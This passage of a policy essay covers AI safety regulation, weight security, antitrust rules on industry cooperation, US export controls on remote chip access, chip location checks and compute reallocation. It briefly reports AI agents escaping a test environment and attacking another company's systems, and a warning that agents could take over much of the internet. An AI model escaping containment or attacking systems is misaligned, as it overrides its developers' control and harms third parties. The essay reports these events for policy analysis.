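| Require two people to approve any transfer, and cap outgoing data | 1 to 3 months | No training of a more capable model | Testers who imitate a hostile state |
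| Vet staff and watch for theft by insiders | 3 to 9 months | Staff who haven't passed work without direct access to weights | Background checks |
| Build an isolated data centre with specially secured hardware | 2 to 4 years | The most dangerous models stay in a small locked-down cluster, or the company doesn't train them | Design standards, faster permits, perhaps space in a government facility |

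The order follows the nuclear plants' cybersecurity milestones, which closed the easiest routes for an attacker first. At each deadline, a team hired by the regulator should test the developer's security by trying to steal a dummy file the size of the real weights. The developer passes if the attempt is unsuccessful.

Government should supply what companies can't buy. A developer can hire good security engineers, but it can't read classified reports about which foreign agency is targeting it or search government records on a job applicant. Many AI researchers come from abroad, so slow vetting would soon create its own backlog, and careless vetting would shut out honest people because of their nationality. Government has less reason to supply money. Anthropic, for example, raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November and doesn't need a grant for its data centres.

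### Clearance to cooperate, and other help that costs no money

Some support costs the treasury almost nothing. The most important kind is telling competitors what they may legally do together for safety.

The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements, such as bare promises between rivals to produce less, as illegal without weighing their benefits. For other collaborations, courts weigh the benefits against the harm. An agreement to slow development together could fall into the first group whatever its motive, while an agreement to fund safety research jointly, with each company setting its own timetable, would be much easier to defend. In September a private lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating a slowdown that may have harmed paying subscribers,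 according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

Companies also have little guidance. The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had issued no replacement by the summer of 2026. AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, as Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Ferguson, the FTC chair, called the request "moat-digging". The Justice Department has been more open to talks. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said in September that it was considering updated guidance and would meet any lab that asked, but that none had, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. In November,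 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether cooperation on safety needs an exemption at all.

Ferguson has a point that companies in an expensive race would all save money by agreeing to slow down, so their request for such an agreement isn't good evidence that the danger is real. But much useful cooperation has nothing to do with speed. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests using the government's 2014 statement on cybersecurity as a model. That statement said that sharing technical information about threats was unlikely to break the law. A similar statement for AI could cover incident reports, newly found weaknesses, test methods and defences. The Justice Department can also review a specific plan in advance and say whether it would object. Neither step prevents private lawsuits, although courts may take the guidance into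 account.

The cleaner way to limit the speed of development itself is through legislation. If Congress makes every developer wait 60 days, companies that obey have not made an agreement with one another. They would then need an exemption only to coordinate their pace before the law takes effect. That exemption should be narrow and temporary, with officials present at the companies' meetings and a published record of what they agreed.

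A shared reporting format would also help. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to satisfy California's SB 53 alongside its existing policy. Writing duplicate documents takes time that staff could spend on safety work, and it makes it easy to write one version for the law and follow another. Even if federal law is a minimum that states can exceed, as Amodei wants, states could accept one common report and ask for additions.

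Immunity from lawsuits would be a bad trade. It would be free in the same sense, and companies would value it highly, but it would remove a reason to take care wherever the rules have a gap. Amodei also opposes it and says complying with the new rules should not shield a company from liability.

### Waiting for the safeguard or operating without it

Everything above takes between a few weeks and four years, which may be too slow for AI. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At that rate, AI would advance as much during an 18-month transition as it previously did in three years. In September Amodei warned that within six to 12 months a group of AI agents could take over much of the internet.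 If anything like that is right, an ordinary phase-in might protect the public from obsolete models while far more dangerous ones are already running.

The regulator can hold back the risky activity until the safeguard is ready, or allow it in the meantime. To see what the choice depends on, suppose that using the newest models is worth $3 billion a month more to society than using older ones, and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Without the safeguard, the chance of a catastrophe starts at 0.1% a month and doubles every six months. The safeguard takes two years to develop.

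| Months | Chance of catastrophe each month | Expected harm each month | Benefit each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 0.1% | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| 7–12 | 0.2% | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| 13–18 | 0.4% | $4 billion | $3 billion |
| 19–24 | 0.8% | $8 billion | $3 billion |

Allowing the activity for the full two years brings $72 billion in benefits and about $90 billion in expected harm. Forbidding it throughout brings neither. The best policy is to allow it for a year and then stop it until the safeguard works, which brings $36 billion in benefits and $18 billion in expected harm. It also cuts the total risk of a catastrophe from about 9% to 1.8%.

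Nobody knows the real numbers. If the risk started at 1% a month, holding back from the first day would be right, and a cautious regulator would lean that way on threshold harms like this one. But the example shows that ordinary extensions are weak because the later months are much more dangerous than the early ones. Permission to operate without a safeguard should therefore end when models reach a stated capability, even if the deadline is still a year away.

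A company also has to hold back the right activity. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A ban on releasing the model would not have prevented this. OpenAI afterwards paused part of its training and slowed other development, so a frontier developer can stop work at short notice when it wants to. If an evaluator is missing, the regulator could let a company keep serving its existing models but not use a new one to build a successor. If security is weak, the regulator would have to stop the company from training more dangerous models, because nobody can recover stolen weights.

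A company is unlikely to hold back for long if its competitors don't. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards, and one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that under the new policy, the company would not stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. That reasoning is a good argument for a law that binds all developers.

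An American law can't bind Chinese labs, and Amodei puts the American lead over them at rarely more than six to 12 months. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use between a sixth and a half of that lead if all progress stopped, and less in practice, because researchers could keep using older models. A four-year halt while companies build secure data centres would last several times as long as the lead. Quick security measures therefore matter a great deal, because they determine how much a developer can safely do before its data centre is finished.

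A hold also needs an end condition. For weight security, the staged theft can serve as the test. No comparable test exists for whether a very capable model would act against its developers' wishes, and Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of such systems. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think case-by-case approval will therefore fail and give dangerous work "a stamp of approval". If they are right, "hold until safe" means a ban of unknown length, much like the one Casar and Sanders propose. In that case, Congress should vote on it as a ban instead of leaving a regulator to impose one by never finding a model safe enough.

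## Applying this to stricter rules on computing power

Rules on computing power often restrict equipment that companies have already bought, and they come in three kinds. Access rules limit who may buy or rent chips, and a data centre subject to one may have to wait for a licence. Location rules require owners to show where their chips are, which is hard with old chips that lack the necessary features. Use rules limit what a company may do with chips it lawfully holds. They require no new equipment, but the company has to give up its most valuable use of the chips.

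### Renting chips to Chinese companies

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent time on the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, moved to stop this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It announced the rule on 16 November and put it into force three days later.

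Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips would exceed the limit. In a year, that many H100s can do about $10^{25}$ useful operations, the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. A customer with 10,000 of them would reach it in a month.

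The rule applies to chips that are already installed. If a data centre starts renting more than the limit to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, which needs a licence even though the chips haven't moved. Data centres that were renting more than the limit to Chinese companies before the rule have until February to get a licence.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
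| 19 December 2026 | Shipments already on their way must arrive by now to qualify for the old rules |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that already served Chinese companies need a licence to continue |

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule has no grandfather clause, so contracts signed before it get no protection beyond the 90 days. Many of those contracts will also need amending, because a data centre may have to find out who its customers' customers are, and the existing terms may give it no right to ask.

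The 90 days are the weakest part of the design. A data centre must have the licence by February, not just have applied for it, so meeting the deadline depends partly on how fast BIS works. The EU avoided this problem when it extended its medical device deadline, because manufacturers only had to apply by the original date. BIS could likewise let a data centre that files a complete application by mid-January carry on until it gets an answer, provided it takes on no more Chinese business. This would give the companies that the rule is meant to restrict more computing time, so the permission should expire after a month or two.

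BIS could remove some of the uncertainty with a page of guidance on two points. The 90-day provision applies to data centres that provide "significant" computing power, but the rule doesn't define the word. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS probably means the same limit as for exports, but the rule also doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift. If BIS waits for the public comments, it will have four weeks to issue the guidance.

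How much relief these data centres deserve depends partly on what they could have foreseen, and BIS had sent mixed signals. It had once advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the seller ships nothing to the user. In May 2025 it warned that supplying cloud companies that train models for Chinese firms could be a sign of a prohibited military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). In May 2026 it told genuine data centre operators that it did not require them to stop using their chips "until further notice" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). A data centre that took on Chinese customers in 2023 therefore has a fair claim to some time to adjust, but the claim is weaker for one built for Chinese customers in 2026, after the warning.

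BIS also maintains that a 2023 rule already imposed part of the ban, covering chips exported for a data centre that gives more than half its computing power to a restricted company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS wants companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. Whether or not BIS is right, its claim undermines the 90-day window, because a data centre that applies for a licence will presumably have to describe its Chinese business, and the description could expose it or its suppliers to penalties for earlier exports. BIS would probably get more applications, and learn more, if it promised leniency to operators that had relied on its old advice and disclosed everything by the deadline.

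Data centres may also doubt that the rule will last. BIS had pushed for a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress hasn't passed it, so WilmerHale questions whether BIS has authority for everything in the rule. An operator that expects to win in court has less reason to turn customers away now.

Some other companies got less time, and others got more. BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore wait for chips while an American competitor in the same city doesn't. Holland & Knight says some foreign chip designers, including Israeli ones, face immediate disruption. The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, as *BIS Buys a New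 Toaster* notes, so some Chinese customers may try to rent computing power there.

### What earlier export controls offered

BIS has used gentler methods before, such as the temporary general licence, which lets every company that meets its conditions continue a listed activity for a limited time without applying. BIS added two of these licences in October 2023, when it tightened its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that they covered work done for companies headquartered in less sensitive places.

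Nobody has to apply for a temporary general licence, so it can't create a queue. But officials learn little about who is using it, so it suits a group of companies they trust as a whole. BIS could hardly give one to every data centre with Chinese customers. It could instead issue a narrow wind-down licence, which would let a data centre keep serving a customer's existing models for three months but not train new ones. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) paraphrases the remote-access rule as barring licence exceptions "unless BIS provides otherwise", which leaves room for such a licence.

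The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for favoured countries and approved companies. The rule took effect on 13 January, companies had to comply from 15 May, and the baseline security standards for approved data centres would have applied from January 2026 (JD Supra, 2025). Allowing four months for paperwork and a year for security work was a sensible way to stage the deadlines.

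No company had to comply with the rule. The new administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but formally rescinded it only in November 2026, as part of the remote-access rule. Companies that had prepared early wasted some of their money, so those that waited were better off and may remember that when they decide what to do before February.

South Korean chipmakers had a different experience, which shows what happens when a firm must keep renewing its relief. Samsung and SK Hynix make much of their memory in China with American equipment, and from 2023 the US let them import most of it without individual licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) ended that arrangement from 31 December 2025. The Commerce Department gave the companies 120 days to apply for and obtain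 licences. It announced in advance that it intended to approve what they needed to run their existing plants, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology.

That announcement helped the companies more than the 120 days did, because they knew their factories wouldn't have to close. BIS then gave them a licence for 2026, and they now need a new one each year. *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions*, in The Standard, reported in November that SK Hynix was still negotiating its licence for 2027. It was also asking to equip an empty part of its plant in Dalian, arguing that the extra income would help pay for factories in New York worth about $45 billion. Kaplow warned that deciding relief case by case invites costly lobbying, and a company that can offer factories in return has a lot of leverage.

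The distinction between running a plant and upgrading it has also caused trouble. The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips* reports that Samsung is converting its Xi'an plant from making memory chips with about 200 layers to making chips with 286. Samsung maintains that the work follows US rules because it adds no capacity. American utilities made similar arguments about which repairs counted as routine.

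The tighter terms didn't make the companies leave, either. Samsung's investment in Xi'an rose by 68% in 2025, and SK Hynix's investment in its Wuxi plant doubled, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix pour fresh investment into aging China factories*. Strong demand for memory probably explains most of this, but the companies may also be preparing in case a licence isn't renewed. *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, cites three people who said both companies have tested Chinese etching machines. Samsung denies it, and SK Hynix declined to comment. The tests reportedly began in about 2024, before the annual licences, when it was already uncertain whether Washington would keep allowing the imports. If the report is right, that uncertainty has given Chinese toolmakers a chance to win two of the world's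 best customers, which is the opposite of what the controls are for. Yearly renewals prolong the uncertainty. A three-year licence limited to existing production would reduce it without loosening the restriction.

### Checking where a chip is

Export controls work only if the chips stay where the exporter sent them. Some have been smuggled into China, and a government can't easily watch every server in Malaysia. A location check uses the fact that no signal can travel faster than light.

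A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. If the round trip takes $t$ seconds and signals travel at speed $v$, the chip can be no further away than:

$$d = \frac{v \times t}{2}$$

Light travels about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away by fibre, or 1,500 even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip isn't in China. Using several servers can narrow the area further.

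A smuggler can delay a chip's answer but can't speed it up, so a chip can seem further away than it is but not closer. A fast answer can therefore prove that a chip is in Malaysia, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is in China, because cables take detours and networks get congested. Regulators should treat a slow answer as a reason to look more closely. The check fails if someone extracts the secret key and answers from a computer in Kuala Lumpur. It also doesn't show who is using the chip. A chip in Malaysia that a company in Beijing uses remotely would pass, so location checks can't replace the remote-access rule.

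In November 2026, before any law required it to, Nvidia introduced a requirement that cloud companies outside the United States use Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring chips in data centres. A supplier can impose such a condition much faster than a legislature can, and it bears most of the cost of writing the software. But Nvidia earns money from the customers it would have to cut off, and a smuggler can stop the monitoring by taking a server offline. A regulator that wants to rely on the tool would need to see the raw results and know what Nvidia does when a chip stops reporting.

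As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on advanced chips before anyone exports, re-exports or transfers the chips abroad. The requirement would not apply to an installed chip until it changes hands.

### Installed chips that lack the feature

That is a reasonable trigger. An owner who keeps using a chip in the same building doesn't have to retrofit it, while a second-hand buyer, who may be a smuggler, gets a chip that can be checked. Shavell similarly proposes upgrading equipment during a renovation, when the extra work is cheapest.

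US purchasing law is more lenient on old equipment. From 23 December 2027, federal agencies may not buy products containing chips from certain Chinese manufacturers. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) explains that agencies may keep using the products they already have, with spare parts, for the rest of the products' lives. Congress passed the ban five years before it takes effect. Long notice and a full exemption for existing equipment are easy to justify when that equipment will wear out and nobody gains much by keeping it.

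AI chips without location checks are different in that some buyers will want them because they lack the checks. Smugglers would pay extra for chips that can't be traced, just as some people would prefer an old AI model that lacks the new safeguards. As with heavy trucks, customers would also stock up before the deadline unless it were the day the regulator proposes the rule.

How to treat an old chip depends on what it can do. Recent chips can already store a key and prove their identity, so adding the check may take only a software update, and a deadline of a few months is enough. The oldest chips can't do this securely, and replacing them early would cost far more than the check is worth, so inspectors can count them instead.

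They needn't count them all. Suppose a data centre registered 10,000 old chips and has secretly sold 500 of them, or 5%. An inspector who picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips will find at least one missing with a probability of:

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$$

If only 50 chips are missing, the same inspection would detect the loss about a quarter of the time, so small thefts could go unnoticed for years. But building a large cluster by stealing 50 chips at a time would be slow. A regulator could pay for these inspections itself, since they are cheap and data centres would otherwise choose the inspector.

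### Moving chips to another use

Use rules come from a newer idea for slowing AI research without switching anything off. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed that once AI development crosses a threshold, companies should move some of their computing power from risky automated AI research to serving customers or safety work.

Such a rule costs a company the difference in value between the chips' old use and their new one. The price of the chips is irrelevant because the company still has them.

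Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses half for automated research and half to serve customers, and a rule makes it move 30,000 from research to customers. A sensible developer will already have divided its chips so that the last one is worth the same in either use, say $2 an hour, because if it were worth more in research, the developer would have moved it there. Moving the first chip therefore costs the developer almost nothing. As it moves more, it gives up more useful experiments and serves customers who will pay less. Assume that for every 10,000 chips moved, the value of the next chip rises by $0.50 an hour in research and falls by $0.50 an hour in serving customers, so the gap between the two uses grows by $1 an hour.

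| Chips moved | Gap for the last chip ($ an hour) | Average gap ($ an hour) | Loss a year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.50 | 44 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 1.00 | 175 |
| 30,000 | 3 | 1.50 | 394 |

At $30,000 each, the 30,000 chips would have cost $900 million, more than twice the yearly loss from reallocating them. If the developer had to switch them off instead, it would lose about $700 million a year, even after saving on electricity. Reallocation therefore costs the developer much less than a shutdown, and customers get more service at lower prices.

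The loss grows with the square of the number of chips, so moving 30,000 costs nine times as much as moving 10,000. Officials could therefore require a small, inexpensive move early, mainly to find out whether they can check it, and leave the expensive part until the threshold is crossed. This result depends on simplifying assumptions, though. A developer that thinks automated research will win it the whole market may value those chips at $20 an hour, and its reported loss would be many times higher. It would also have a strong incentive to report the higher figure, so officials should look at what it pays to rent chips and what it charges customers.

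None of this includes the benefit of slowing the research, which is the reason for the rule. A developer loses $394 million whether or not the research was dangerous, so officials have to decide separately what the reduction in risk is worth.

Transition support matters much less for these rules than for the others. Moving chips between tasks mostly requires software changes, so a few weeks' notice should be enough for a company that already serves customers. A laboratory that sells nothing would need longer because it has to find someone who wants its computing power, and it may have to rent the chips to a competitor. Moving the chips to safety work may take longest, since someone has to come up with enough useful safety experiments to occupy 30,000 chips.

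The hard part is checking whether developers comply. Training a large model leaves a recognisable pattern, because thousands of chips exchange data constantly. But automated research also involves running finished models as agents that write code and analyse results, and this looks much like serving a customer at the chip level. A developer could set up a separate company, sell it access at the normal price and let it do the research. So enforcing a rule based on chip counts would require people inside the developer who can see what the agents are working on. The embedded evaluators that Amodei wants for safety rules could do this too, if there are enough of them.

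Because chips are easy to move, a developer can also cheat easily by moving them back in an afternoon. Random checks at any hour would reveal more than quarterly reports.

### Compensation, buybacks and consolidation

A developer that loses $394 million may ask the public for compensation. The case for compensating a large developer is as weak here as it is under safety rules, and the amount would be hard to calculate because it depends on the value of experiments that only the developer can see. If a legislature decides to pay anyway, it should pay only the difference in value between the two uses of the chips, and only for chips that the developer held before the proposal. Paying for the chips themselves would give the developer in the example $900 million for equipment it still owns.

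Some proposals would go further and take chips out of private hands or move them. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would require countries to gather every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities that inspectors can monitor. This would affect universities, hospitals and small firms, most of which have never trained anything dangerous.

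Owners can keep their chips even if a rule requires moving them. A university could send 64 chips to a monitored data centre and go on using them over the internet. If the chips were offline for six weeks and an hour on each was worth $2, the university would lose about $2,000 of computing time per chip, or $129,000 in all. It would also have to pay for the move and the space. Governments could reasonably cover these costs for small owners, who had little reason to expect the rule and pose little danger themselves. Governments would also have to supply the space, because thousands of owners would need room in approved buildings at the same time. Some users couldn't move their chips even if they were compensated, such as a hospital that has promised patients their data won't leave the site. They would need a monitored exception or different equipment.

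Buybacks make more sense for owners who would rather leave than move. They may also be legally required. Owners rarely win compensation for a regulation, but American governments must pay for property they physically take.

Chips lose value fast, so the price the government offers for them matters a great deal. Suppose a chip cost $30,000 three years ago and now sells for $12,000. If the government offered the original price, it would overpay by $18,000 a chip, and traders would buy old chips abroad to sell to it, much as refrigerant factories produced extra waste gas so they could be paid to destroy it. A fair offer is the second-hand price on the day before the announcement, for chips the owner can show it already had. The rule will push the market price down, so using a later price would make owners bear the whole loss.

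An owner who refuses a buyback offer still has to comply with the rules. American telecom carriers left suspect equipment in place when funding covered only part of the cost of replacing it. A buyback with a fixed budget should therefore start with the largest unmonitored clusters and pay for those in full.

### Public computing power

A government that buys chips or builds its own cluster can lend computing power to people who can't afford it. Several are doing or planning this. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public cluster, and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, though the state still has to fund it. The National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in January 2024, gives American researchers access to computers, data and models from federal agencies and companies. The EU is opening its public supercomputers to startups and researchers through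 "AI factories", and plans "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each.

These schemes mostly aim to help countries compete in AI, but they could also help those affected by a stricter rule. Small developers required to test their models for dangerous abilities, and independent evaluators, may lack the chips to test properly. If one thorough evaluation takes 50,000 chip-hours, or $100,000 at $2 an hour, a public cluster of 1,000 chips could support about 175 a year. Under an access rule, public computing power could serve researchers in countries such as Malaysia whose local suppliers are waiting for licences, provided someone checks who the users are.

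The public could end up paying for the work that the rule is meant to slow. A single European gigafactory would have as many chips as the developer in the example has in total. If its users used 30% of its capacity for automated AI research, they would replace everything the developer had to give up.

Even if the free chips are restricted to safety work, they can still let a company shift its own resources to other research. Suppose a developer was going to spend $10 million on computing power for safety tests, and the government provides it for free. The developer can run the tests on the public cluster and spend its own $10 million on speeding up its research. Lending to outside evaluators and universities avoids most of this problem, since they have no frontier research to fund. Developers should get help only if they couldn't otherwise have afforded the tests.

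A cap on each project would limit the worst misuse. One million H100 hours comes to about $1.4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, or a seventh of the EU's threshold, which is plenty for most academic work but too little to train a frontier model from scratch. The operator would have to add up the hours of related applicants, or a company could split one training run among seven related startups. A cap won't stop a researcher from finding a way to train models with less compute, which could speed up every developer. The operator can ask about this risk when reviewing applications, but will often have to guess how likely it is.
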